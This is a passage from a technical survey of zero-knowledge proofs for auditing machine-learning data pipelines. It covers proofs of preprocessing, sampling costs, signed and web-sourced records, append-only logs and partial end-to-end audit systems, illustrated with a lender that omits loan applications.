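ezDPS combines the checks. After the prover has committed to the results, the verifier picks a random number, say 5. Adding 5 times the first list to 25 times the second gives (−85, 95). The weighted sum of the record with this new list is −265, and so is 5 · 2 + 25 · (−11). A prover with a wrong result would almost certainly fail in a large field. This check needs only two multiplications of private values. For a heart trace with 750 measurements and 33 weighted sums, it needs 750 instead of 24,750.

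Wang and Hoang measured the cost of each stage for one heart trace, using a single thread on a 2020 laptop:

| Stage | Constraints | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| Wavelets | 75,439 | About 160 s |
| Principal components | 750 | About 17 s |
| Classification | Over 110,322 | 142–339 s |

The wavelet stage is slow mainly because the circuit has to compare the differences with the threshold. At these speeds, the first two stages would take about 88 hours for all 1,800 traces in the dataset, though a server would be much faster. Fixed-point arithmetic lowered the pipeline's accuracy by up to two percentage points.

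Wang and Hoang designed the system for customers who send a record to a company and want proof that the company processed it with its committed model. The average and the weights are part of that model, and the proof doesn't show that they came from any particular training data. To show this, the company could prove that the weights satisfy the equation that defines principal components, which would be easier than proving that it computed them correctly. The company would also have to prove that it kept the most important components.

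### Cropping, resizing and decoding images

Cropping is simple in a circuit, because each pixel of the new image must equal a particular pixel of the old one. Resizing adds arithmetic, since halving an image might mean averaging each block of four pixels. If the four values are 10, 13, 20 and 22, their sum is 65, and the circuit checks that 65 = 4 · 16 + 1, so the new pixel is 16. The prover must also hash the original to show that it started from the committed image, and this hashing can take more work than the edit.

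PhotoProof, an early system for proving image edits, was too slow for practical use. Balan and colleagues report that it took 367 seconds to generate the keys and another 306 seconds to prove an edit to an image of 128 by 128 pixels. ZK-IMG was about 100 times faster and could handle high-definition images on ordinary hardware. A later system, by Ko and colleagues, takes less than a second to prove that parts of an ultra-high-definition image were blacked out. VerITAS proves crops and resizes of photographs that carry a signed record of their origin.

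With *ZK-IMG* (2022), an image's owner can hide both the original and the edited image and publish only their hashes with a proof of the edit. A proof of training could then start from the hash of the edited image, which would link the two proofs.

More recent work has looked for more efficient methods for specific tasks. *JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) proposes signatures that stay valid when someone crops a picture. According to the paper, ZK-IMG is slower and larger than this method, and VerITAS needs a lot of computing power and bandwidth. Both, however, support edits other than cropping. In *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), Awan and Collomosse prove distances between hidden values in seconds, and a verifier can check the proofs in milliseconds. They apply this to perceptual hashes, fingerprints that change little when an image changes little. A filter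 for near-duplicates makes the same comparison.

Training software needs pixels, but most image files are compressed. To decode a JPEG, software unpacks codes of varying length, multiplies the results by fixed factors, transforms each block of 8 by 8 values and limits every pixel to the range from 0 to 255. The multiplications and the transform use public constants, so proving them takes little computation. Unpacking is harder to prove because the start of each code depends on all the codes before it. Balan and colleagues expect proofs of such conversions to be "quite involved". The number of images is also an obstacle, since proving a billion images at one second each would take one machine about 32 years.

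### Cutting text into tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are numbered pieces of text. The most common way to choose them is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. *Large Language Models* (2026) uses the string "abcababc" as an example. The pair "ab" appears three times, so it becomes a new token, d, and the string becomes d c d d c. The most frequent pair is now "d c", and replacing it with e gives e d e. A finished tokenizer applies its learned merges to new text in a fixed order.

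To prove tokenization, a circuit must check that the encoder made every merge it should have made. Checking only that the tokens decode to the original text isn't enough. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines a tokenizer by two functions, one that encodes text and one that decodes tokens. Encoding a text and then decoding it must return the same text, but other sequences of tokens can decode to that text too. For example, if the token d stands for "ab" and e stands for "abc", then the sequences e, d c, and a b c all decode to "abc". A company could use this to get a banned word past a filter that looks for a particular token.

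There appears to be no published proof system built specifically for tokenizers. Some systems leave tokenization to the verifier. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), for instance, starts its proof from tokens, which the verifier compares with public hashes. This works for a prompt the verifier can read, but not for a hidden training corpus.

Song includes tokenization in the statement that FlashProve-Next proves about each response. The system encodes the customer's text separately from control markers, so that nobody can insert a marker by writing it as ordinary text. A trainer could prove the tokenization of a corpus the same way, though it would have far more text to cover, or it could use a zkVM.

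### Duplicates and word lists

To remove exact duplicates, a company can hash every document, sort the hashes and keep the first document in each run of equal hashes. The proof needs the same sorting and equality checks as the lender's grouped count. At TruthTable's average of 55 seconds for a million rows, a billion hashes would take about 15 hours, not counting the work of hashing the documents.

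It is harder to prove that near-duplicates were removed. A billion documents form about 5 · 10^17 pairs, too many to compare them all, so software compares only the pairs that a shortcut marks as likely matches. As with V3DB's searches, a valid proof doesn't rule out near-duplicates that the shortcut missed.

A word filter can work as a small machine that remembers how much of a banned word it has just read. To find "ab", it needs three states:

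| State | Next letter is a | Next letter is b | Any other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: nothing matched | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1: "a" matched | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2: "ab" found | 2 | 2 | 2 |

For "cab", the machine starts in state 0, stays there after "c", moves to state 1 after "a", and moves to state 2 after "b". The circuit looks up each move in this table, so it needs one lookup per letter. A longer word list makes the table larger but doesn't add lookups. FlashProve-Next uses a machine of this type to prove that a response stopped at an agreed phrase. The same method would work for a corpus filter.

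### Filters that use another model

Word lists can't be used to detect abusive images or paraphrases of copyrighted text, so companies use classifiers and must prove the inference behind each decision. If the auditor only wants to know that no abusive material stayed in the corpus, the company can skip the proofs for rejected items.

These proofs have become much cheaper. *Sable* reports 92.5 seconds to prove a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens with one graphics processor, or 6.4 cents at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. When the prover handled four such sequences together, each cost 4.4 cents and took about half a trillionth of a second per parameter per token. Anthropic's FlashProve has a similar rate on different hardware and also hides the weights. By default it proves only the next token after a text, which is enough for a classifier that answers "keep" or "drop".

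Older estimates of proving time are misleading for filtering. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that zkLLM, a system from 2024, would need about 18 days to prove 2,000 generated tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model. The estimate multiplies 803 seconds by the number of tokens, but according to *Sable*, those 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens at once. A filter reads each document in one pass, so the multiplication doesn't apply. Without it, zkLLM still took 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, partly because it ran on older hardware.

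Suppose a corpus has 10 trillion tokens and the company proves the classifier's decision on every document. The lower estimate uses 0.5 picoseconds per parameter per token, and the higher one uses 5 picoseconds.

| Size of classifier | Processor-hours at the lower rate | Cost at the lower rate | Cost at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters | 139,000 | $350,000 | $3.5 million |
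| 1 billion parameters | 1.4 million | $3.5 million | $35 million |
| 32.5 billion parameters | 45 million | $113 million | — |

The higher rate is probably more realistic for small classifiers, because some of the work doesn't shrink with the model. Sable took 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds on a model that uses only 3.3 billion of its parameters per token. The largest classifier has only a lower estimate because the lower rate comes from a model of that size.

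Proving the filtering still takes much longer than doing it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in the same integer format, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Proving a filter that ran for a week would therefore keep the same machines busy for most of a year or longer.

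Storing and checking the proofs is also a problem. With the largest classifier in the table, Sable would produce about 610 million proofs of 239 MiB each, or 153 petabytes in total, for perhaps 40 terabytes of text. Checking them would take a single processor core about 500 years. Recursion could combine the proofs, but that part of Sable is unfinished. Sable's proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, so a company with private documents would need another system.

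### Checking a random sample

A company can avoid most of this cost by proving only a random sample of its decisions. If a share σ of the items was handled wrongly and the auditor checks k random items, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − σ)^k.

| Share of wrong decisions | Items for a 95% chance | Items for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
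| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The formula doesn't include the size of the corpus. Proving 459 decisions by the 32.5-billion-parameter classifier would cost about $20 if each document had 4,096 tokens, compared with $113 million for the whole corpus. Proving 46,050 decisions would cost about $2,000.

Sampling is much weaker at detecting rare violations. If a company kept 1,000 pirated books among 10 billion documents, a sample of 46,050 documents would have less than a 0.5% chance of including one. A rightsholder with a short list of books would do better to ask for a proven search of the corpus for those books.

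The auditor has to draw the sample from the raw items, because a sample of the finished corpus would never include a document that the company wrongly deleted. The company must commit to the raw items and to its decision on each one before it learns which decisions it has to prove.

A company that generates the sample itself by hashing its commitment can keep changing a salt until it gets a convenient sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 items misses every error 37% of the time, so about three attempts would be enough. Song sets the sample size high enough to withstand 2^64 attempts. FlashProve-Next needs 315 samples, spread over three categories, to keep the risk of missing a provider that gets half the work wrong below one in a trillion. It needs 2,073 if the provider gets a tenth wrong. A seed from outside makes smaller samples safe. When half the work is wrong, Song's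 version with an external seed needs 153 samples, although it also accepts a higher risk of about one in a million.

Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that use sampling to prove randomly chosen steps of a training run. Sampling suits steps that treat each item separately, such as decoding, tokenizing or classifying. An average or a sort depends on all the records, so the company should prove those in full, which takes little computation.

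### Is preprocessing still neglected?

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reviewed 17 papers and found that 12 dealt with inference, four with training and only two with data and preprocessing. Neither of those two, ezDPS and ZKAUDIT, proves how a company prepared its training data, because ezDPS processes a customer's record with a finished model and ZKAUDIT starts from a finished training table. The review also lists z-score normalization as part of ezDPS, but Wang and Hoang describe only wavelets, principal components and classification in their ezDPS paper.

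Other surveys also suggest that proofs of preprocessing are rare. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) divides the field into training, testing and inference, with no category for preprocessing. Balan and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Xing and colleagues that found few proofs of data operations. Balan and colleagues also knew of no work besides ezDPS that proves wavelet transforms and principal component analysis for machine learning.

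Newer papers have added proofs of individual preprocessing steps, usually within a system built for another purpose. ZKBoost bins features to train trees, and FlashProve-Next tokenizes text to prove a response. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties proofs of fine-tuning to the origin of the data and argues that verifying training is "hollow" without credible claims about the data. The larger systems, such as Sable and FlashProve, still focus on inference.

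The count overstates the practical gap because the review covered papers on machine learning as a service and left out provable databases, zkVMs and proofs of image edits. With those tools, a lender with a table of applications can already prove its filters, filled-in missing values, categories and z-scores. A company that trains on compressed images or trillions of tokens has fewer options, and for most steps it would have to settle for checking a sample of the data.

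## What ties committed data to the real world?

The lender's chain of proofs begins at C0, its commitment to the raw applications, so it doesn't show that those applications are genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies how well a model should generalize to new data, assumes an authenticated dataset and notes that earlier proofs of training do the same. It suggests that trusted sources, outside authentication or further proofs could justify this assumption. Each of these shifts some trust from the lender to another party, so the auditor has to know who that party is and how it could cheat.

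### Records signed by their issuer

The issuer of a record signs it digitally with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a payroll company signs an applicant's payslip, the lender can't change the income it lists without invalidating the signature.

The lender can check the payslip's signature inside a proof, so the auditor doesn't have to see the payslip. For every row, the lender proves that it knows a payslip with a valid signature, that the payslip and the row give the same income, and that the row belongs to C0.

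*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) summarizes a method that Policharla developed with Sanjam Garg and others for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. On a 4 GB dataset, the proof added an overhead of about 4,000 times and was less than a tenth the size of the data. According to Balan and colleagues, Garg's team also proposed that the prover show it knows valid signatures for the committed inputs. The proposal extends to fine-tuning, but the team gave no details of how to build the system for that case.

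Checking a separate signature for every row can take longer than the rest of a small audit. On a gaming graphics card, RISC Zero's zkVM took 4.1 seconds to prove that one hash-based signature was valid, so 1,000 payslips would take over an hour. An issuer of many records can instead put them in a Merkle tree and sign only the root. The lender then proves one signature for the whole set and a few hashes for each record.

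In *ZKPROV*, Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025) have an authority such as a hospital approve a whole dataset, then tie a language model to it without proving every training step. Generating a proof takes less than a second. They describe the guarantee as statistical, meaning that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the approved data. Unlike a full proof of training, this doesn't rule out exposure to other data.

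An audit that uses signed records depends on the issuer to state the facts correctly and keep its private key safe. It still depends on the lender to include every applicant.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

The main provenance standard for photographs, video and audio comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A C2PA camera attaches a manifest to each picture. The manifest is a signed set of statements about how, when and where the camera took the picture, together with a hash that ties the statements to the picture. Editing software can add its own signed entries.

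Leica released the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony lists several models that also sign video. C2PA says more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives a stricter count of 54 products from 31 companies that had passed its conformance program by May 14, 2026.

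Manifests are optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. A company that collects training images from the web would therefore probably find few with intact manifests. It could prove that it kept only signed images, but the rule has to specify whose signatures count. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if nobody has tampered with it and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list. A rule that accepted any valid manifest would let the company sign images with its own key.

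The C2PA standard also has security problems. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid months later, because C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores the location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect. Golaszewski and colleagues entered a false location, and a validator that met C2PA's requirements displayed it without a warning. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

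Golaszewski and colleagues recommend not using C2PA for legal evidence yet. An auditor can avoid some of C2PA's problems by writing stricter checks into the audit function F. For example, F could check every certificate against a dated list of revoked ones and ignore any field outside the signed part of the file.

The reliability of a signed photograph also depends on where in the device it is signed. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that a signing app can't tell whether the pixels it receives came from the camera's sensor, and proposes hardware that protects the whole path from sensor to signature. Even with perfect hardware, a photograph of a forged payslip would carry a valid signature. Signing is less developed for other sensors. In 2025 Balan and colleagues reported that microphones that sign their recordings were not yet on sale, so researchers had simulated them with cryptocurrency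 wallets.

An auditor who relies on C2PA must trust the camera maker and the authorities that issue certificates. If someone crops or resizes a picture, the original signature no longer matches, and the auditor must also trust the editing software, unless the company proves that the new picture is a cropped or resized copy of the signed one.

### Proofs that data came from a website

Most of the facts a lender needs come without a signature. An applicant can download a balance from a bank's website, and TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, protects the download. But the applicant's browser and the bank share the keys that authenticate the data, so the applicant could change the balance and authenticate the false one with the same keys. A saved copy of the session therefore can't prove the balance to a third party.

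*πCreds* (2026) distinguishes two ways to get around this problem without changing the website. In the first, introduced by a system called Town Crier, secure hardware fetches the page. The second, which began with the DECO system, uses only cryptography and has several implementations in production.

TLSNotary, an open-source project of the second type, offers two modes. In the first, the applicant and a verifier run the TLS connection jointly, so neither ever holds the full keys and the applicant can't forge a reply. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes the other mode, in which the verifier forwards the encrypted traffic between the applicant and the website and keeps a copy. The applicant then proves in zero knowledge that the session keys were derived from the secret agreed at the start of the connection and fit the recorded traffic. In both modes the applicant can reveal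 the balance and hide the rest of the page.

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives these times for a request of 1 KB and a reply of 2 KB:

| Connection | Joint mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 5G phone network | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| Fiber | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |

The joint mode is slow mainly because the applicant has to upload about 30 MB before the connection starts. On a 5-megabit-per-second line, the upload alone takes 52 seconds. But each applicant needs to do this only once, and a 50 KB reply adds less than two seconds in either mode.

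The TLSNotary software is still young. The project published a report on its first beta version on November 14, 2026. In its roadmap, PSE, the Ethereum research group behind the project, planned version 1.0 for the second half of the year and listed work on TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused.

The proxy mode is safe only if nobody can redirect the connection between the verifier and the website. In both modes, anyone who wasn't part of the session has to trust the verifier. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how a notary signs a commitment to the session, and others later check the parts that the applicant reveals against that signature. A notary who colluded with the applicant could sign a session that never took place. The lender shouldn't act as the notary for its own applicants, because it could invent both the people and their balances. A regulator could act as the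 notary or appoint one.

The audit also relies on the website being honest, and even an honest website may provide only some of the relevant data. An applicant with savings at one bank and debts at another can prove the savings and not mention the debts.

### Dates the lender can't change

A timestamp authority can record when C0 arrived by signing the commitment together with the current time, or the lender can post the commitment to a public ledger. Gu and colleagues suggest a blockchain such as Ethereum. One Merkle root a day covers any number of applications, so timestamps cost very little.

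A timestamp shows that the commitment existed by a certain moment, but it may be much older. If the auditor needs to rule that out, the lender can include in the commitment a random number that a public source has just released.

The date must also be hard to replace. In C2PA, the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Golaszewski and colleagues could therefore swap in a different timestamp without detection. The auditor should read the date of C0 from the public register, not from a file the lender supplies.

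Here the audit relies on the authority's clock and private key, or on the people who run the ledger. Neither provides evidence about whether the data are true.

### An inspector who reads the database once

In PoneglyphDB, a trusted auditor compares the raw database with the commitment. "Inspector" is a clearer name for this role, because other people may choose the audit questions. In Gu and colleagues' example, a hospital opens its patient database to a government body, and research institutions then send queries without seeing any records. PoneglyphDB allows for several inspectors.

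The inspector should compute the commitment on a separate computer with independent software, because the lender's program could display the expected value regardless of what the table contained. One inspection then supports any number of proofs about the same data, but adding new applications changes the commitment. Gu and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree, where an update changes only part of the tree, but the inspector still has to check the new records or leave them unendorsed.

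Financial auditors test records in two directions, and the inspector needs both. Picking rows from the table and contacting those applicants can reveal invented people, but not omitted ones. An inspector who picked 50 of the lender's 875 rows would find 50 real applicants and no sign of the 125 who were left out. To find omissions, the inspector has to start with records outside the table, such as emails or branch appointments, and look for the matching rows.

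The audit now depends on the inspector's honesty and skill. Policharla points out that auditors have typically been for-profit organizations paid by the companies they audit, which creates a serious conflict of interest. It would help if the regulator chose the inspector and the lender only paid the bill.

### Why no proof can reveal a record that never entered the table

Suppose one lender received 875 applications and committed to all of them, while another received 1,000, deleted 125, and committed to the same 875 rows. If both use the same salt, they publish the same commitment and can give the same answer to every query with the same proof.

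Any test a verifier could run on these messages gives the same result for both lenders, so a verifier who accepts the honest lender must also accept the dishonest one. Faster proofs, larger circuits or stronger cryptography can't change this, because the difference between the two lenders lies entirely outside the table. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence that the lender doesn't control.

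### Numbers and outside counts

The simplest evidence is a serial number. The lender's website gives each applicant the next number on submission, before anyone looks at the application. To prove that its table contains every number from 1 to the public total, the lender can then sort the table by number and prove that each number is one more than the previous one.

If the lender deletes 125 rows, this proof fails. The lender could renumber the remaining rows from 1 to 875, but then most applicants would hold a number that no longer matches their row, and anyone with a number above 875 could show that the total is wrong. Honest lenders will also have some unused numbers, for example from abandoned forms. They should keep these in the table, mark them as void, and publish how many there are.

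Another organization may already have a count to compare with the number of rows in the committed table. When a lender checks an applicant's credit report, the credit bureau records the inquiry. If the bureau recorded 1,000 inquiries and the lender's table has 875 rows, the lender needs to explain the difference. There may be an innocent reason, since a lender might check some applicants twice and others not at all.

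A count doesn't help if the lender replaces the 125 missing people with 125 invented ones. Detecting this would require the bureau to commit to its list of names. The lender could then use the product test from the query proofs to show that its own list contains the same people. This works only if both write the names identically and the bureau doesn't help the lender cheat.

Sharma (2026), in *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, developed a related check for cases where a bank suspects another company of training a model on stolen customer records. The bank publishes a timestamped commitment to its records. The other company proves its training and, for each training record, whether that record is in the bank's set. In tests on credit card data, this check added 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds per record, or about 20 MB and 4.5 seconds for 1,000 applications.

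The training proof uses commitments to the table's columns, while the membership check uses commitments to its rows, and Sharma has to assume that both contain the same data. The membership check tests whether the training records are on the outside list, so it can detect records that shouldn't be in the table, but not applicants who are missing from it. To detect missing applicants, the lender would have to prove that everyone on the outside list is in the table.

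### Receipts for applicants

Applicants know that they applied, so they can check the table themselves. When someone applies, the lender sends a signed receipt with the application number, a copy of the record and its salt. At the end of each day, the lender publishes the Merkle root and sends each applicant the neighboring hashes. With 1,000 applications in the tree, an app on the applicant's phone can recompute the root from the receipt and ten hashes.

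An applicant whose record is missing won't get hashes that lead to the published root. The signed receipt is then evidence against the lender. Signed receipts also protect an honest lender from people who falsely claim to have applied. They can reveal altered records too, since the applicant's copy would no longer match the committed record if the lender moved an application to another year or group.

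With 125 of 1,000 applications missing, one random receipt holder has a 12.5% chance of exposing the omission. For k holders the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.125)^k.

All the missing applicants are declined members of group B, so the auditor can do better by asking people in that group:

| Receipt holders asked | From all 1,000 applicants | From the 500 in group B | From the 300 declined in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
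| 1 | 12.5% | 25% | 42% |
| 5 | 49% | 76% | 93% |
| 10 | 74% | 94% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 93% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 35 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The true chances are slightly higher, because the auditor wouldn't ask the same person twice. Smaller omissions are harder to find. The lender needed to delete only 84 applications to reach a ratio of 0.8, and asking 20 random holders would expose this 83% of the time. If the lender deleted a single application, asking 20 holders would have a 2% chance of exposing it.

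These figures assume that the auditor can reach random applicants. The lender's own customer list wouldn't work for this because it would leave out the same 125 people, but the auditor could use the credit bureau's list or let applicants check for themselves. If each of the 125 had a 2% chance of checking, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them did. People the lender has turned down may be more willing to check than most.

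### Append-only logs

The lender could still publish two roots, one over 1,000 applications for the applicants and one over 875 for the auditor. Every receipt and every proof would pass verification. To prevent this, everyone has to use the same root, which an append-only log is meant to ensure.

A log is a Merkle tree that grows. Its operator regularly publishes the new root and the number of entries, and proves that the old entries are still there. With four records the root was C = H(h12, h34). After two more records arrive, the new root is

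C′ = H(C, h56).

Anyone who saved C can ask for h56, compute H(C, h56) and compare the result with C′. If the operator had deleted or changed one of the first four records, the two values would not match. Web browsers rely on logs like this to expose certificates obtained without the website owner's knowledge.

The operator could show different logs to different people, so applicants, the auditor and perhaps a consumer group should compare the roots they receive. A log also can't help with applications that never enter it. The lender's options now look like this:

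| What the lender does with the 125 | Serial numbers | Outside count | Receipts and a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them after registration | 125 gaps | 875 against 1,000 | The old root no longer fits |
| Deletes them before registration and renumbers the rest | No gaps, but applicants hold other numbers | 875 against 1,000 | 125 people can't find their records |
| Replaces them with invented people before registration | No gaps | The count matches | 125 people can't find their records |
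| Registers them under 2024 | Numbers out of line with the dates | 875 against 1,000 for 2025 | Their copies show another date |
| Never gives them a number or a receipt | No gaps | 875 against 1,000 | No receipts to check |

The last row is the hardest case because a loan officer who discourages someone before the form is complete leaves no record, and the credit bureau may not have one either. Regulators sometimes send test applicants to look for this treatment, and a lender can't avoid such a test by editing its data.

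### Genuine signatures on false data

A signer can also lie or be deceived. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid C2PA signature shows which key signed the statements and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. The Nikon camera that signed an AI-generated image is one example. An employer could also sign inflated payslips for relatives, and no signature check could detect it.

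An attacker can also use false records for data poisoning. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Carlini and colleagues showing that this can work. Carlini's team studied image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses had expired, and the team calculated that an attacker could have bought enough of them for about $60 to control 0.01% of the pictures in either of two large datasets.

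A commitment would help against this attack. If the dataset's creators publish a hash of every picture with its address, anyone who downloads a replacement will notice. But Carlini and colleagues also described an attack on Wikipedia, in which somebody inserts false text shortly before the site takes its regular snapshot. Editors may remove the text within minutes, but it stays in the snapshot. A commitment to that snapshot would include the false text, even though the timestamp and website would be correct.

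The lender faces a similar risk. A fraud ring could set up a company, issue signed payslips to 40 people and have them repay small loans on time. From these valid signatures and real repayments, the model might learn that the company's staff are safe borrowers, and the ring could then apply for large loans.

The signature checks can at least help the auditor decide what to investigate. Since the lender has to prove which key signed each payslip, it can also prove the largest share of records that came from any one employer. In a table of 1,000 applicants, 40 from one unknown company would stand out. A large local employer would also have a high share, so the auditor should treat a high share as a reason to call the company, not as proof of fraud.

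## How far have complete audits been built?

No published system seems to prove every step from signed records to a finished audit result. Balan and colleagues proposed a framework for the whole chain and surveyed existing techniques, but they didn't build it. A few other projects have combined two or three stages, but each leaves out something the lender's auditor would need.

### Two banks and a decision tree

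*Zero Knowledge Proofs Towards Verifiable Decentralized AI Pipelines* (Singh, Dayama and Pandit, 2022) describes a chain of proofs across several organizations. Two banks each commit to a table of mortgage applications. A data curator stacks the two tables (which the paper calls "aggregation") and splits the result into male and female applicants. A company then proves how accurate its decision tree is for each group. Every party proves its own step, so an auditor can trace the two accuracy figures back to the banks' tables without reading the tables.

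A decision tree is easy to store as a table. Each row describes one node by listing the feature to test, the threshold, the two possible next nodes, and the label if the path ends there. Suppose node 1 sends incomes up to 40,000 to node 2 and higher incomes to node 3. To prove a decision, the company has to look up node 1, compare the income with the threshold, and look up the next node without revealing which rows it read.

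Singh and colleagues check these lookups by sorting them together with the tree's rows, much as a zkVM checks its memory. For 10,000 lookups in a table of 10,000 rows, this takes about 100,000 multiplications, compared with 1.9 million for the best earlier method they list.

Singh and colleagues timed each operation separately and give no figure for the whole pipeline. On a cloud machine with eight virtual processors, the proofs for 100,000 rows and ten columns took 37 seconds for stacking, 12 for a filter, 50 for a sort and 80 for a join. For a decision tree of 10,000 nodes trained on mortgage data, proving 1,000 predictions took 6 seconds and proving 10,000 took 200. All these times are for public test records, and hiding the records makes the circuit 50–80% larger.

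They trust the banks to supply correct data. That may be reasonable when the banks have no stake in the result, but in the lender's audit one company owns the data, prepares them and runs the model. The system also keeps the number of rows confidential, so the auditor wouldn't notice if there were 875 rows instead of the expected 1,000. Joins work only if each key appears at most once in each table, which rules out an applicant with two applications.

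The proof doesn't cover training. Instead, the company must commit to its tree before the curator commits to the test data, so that the company can't fit the tree to that data.

### Approved inputs and an approved model

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, a framework that manages an audit's paperwork and proofs. It runs setup, key exchange, proving and checking in a fixed order, and a company can switch proof systems without rewriting the rest. In their example, a financial institution has to show that its credit scores came from the approved model and approved inputs. A regulator validates a set of inputs, and each proof shows that its input is in that set, using the set's Merkle root.

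The design includes a workflow for checking a dataset for bias, but the experiments cover only inference. On an Apple M4 Pro computer, proving one prediction took 0.4 or 0.6 seconds for a logistic regression, depending on the proof system, and 0.7 seconds for a small neural network trained on German credit data. The framework added about half a second per audit.

Five image models with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software padded all five circuits to the same size. By their count, the largest model does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest, so the equal times don't imply that bigger models would take the same time.

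They also tested proving only a sample of a model's predictions. When they sampled one request in a thousand, the average computation measured for the credit network was lower than without any proofs. The stream had only 300 requests, so the sample was probably empty, and the figure can't be used to estimate how much computation sampling would take.

A bank that used ZKMLOps would still owe the auditor evidence about where the approved inputs came from and which model its customers get.

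### Training tied to a list of records

Sharma's thesis, which compares training records with a bank's list, also covers training, which the other two projects leave out. It proves each step of gradient descent for linear and logistic regression. With 256 records and 23 features, a step took about 3 seconds to prove and half a second to check. Sharma extrapolates that 100 steps with 30,000 records would take about 10 hours and produce about 16 MB of proofs. The comparison with the bank's list would add 600 MB.

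In one test, Sharma mixed the bank's records into training sets of 4,096, in shares from 5% to 100%, and the auditor identified every one. The test included no forged proofs, so it shows that honest proofs verify but not how the system handles cheating.

Sharma assumes that the column and row commitments hold the same data, so someone could cheat by training on stolen records and presenting a clean set of rows for comparison. Sharma suggests comparing the two commitments at one random point, much as Artemis does, but hasn't built this.

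A zkVM can avoid the double commitment because one program can read the table once and use it for everything. Ray and El Jazmi's 2024 paper *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Machine Learning* used RISC Zero to prove a linear regression on 60,000 records, including the random noise that protects individuals. The proof took 55 minutes to generate and 47 seconds to check. The regression fits a straight line, which needs only a few sums over the data, whereas gradient descent must go through records again at every step.

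Side by side, the three partial chains look like this:

| Link | Singh and colleagues | Scaramuzza and colleagues | Sharma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the records | Trusted | Trusted | Compared with one bank's list |
| Selection and joining | Proved | Left out | Left out |
| Training | Left out | Left out | Proved for simple models |
| Predictions | Proved | Proved | Left out |
| Links between the proofs | Shared commitments | One stage only | Assumed |

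Together they cover most of what the lender needs, but they use different proof systems and commitments, so someone would have to write linking proofs before the output of one could serve as the input of another.

### From proving the training to testing the result

For neural networks, training is the hardest stage to prove. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, the 2024 system that uses recursion to join training steps, needed 882 seconds to prove each step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Recursion keeps the final proof small, but the prover still has to work through every step.

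Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by proving how well the finished model performs:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable results.
2. The trainer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor then picks the test passages and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result.

The trainer can't tune the model to the test because the weights are fixed before the passages arrive. The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their losses are the negative logarithms of those probabilities, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the average is 1.39. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, so a change in training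 can shift the loss enough to measure.

Proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds on a 512-token passage for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights, which relies on elliptic curves, takes two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models and about half an hour for the largest, but the trainer does it only once. These totals come from timing the operations separately on made-up numbers and adding up the results, so a complete run might take longer.

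### What a test of the finished model can't show

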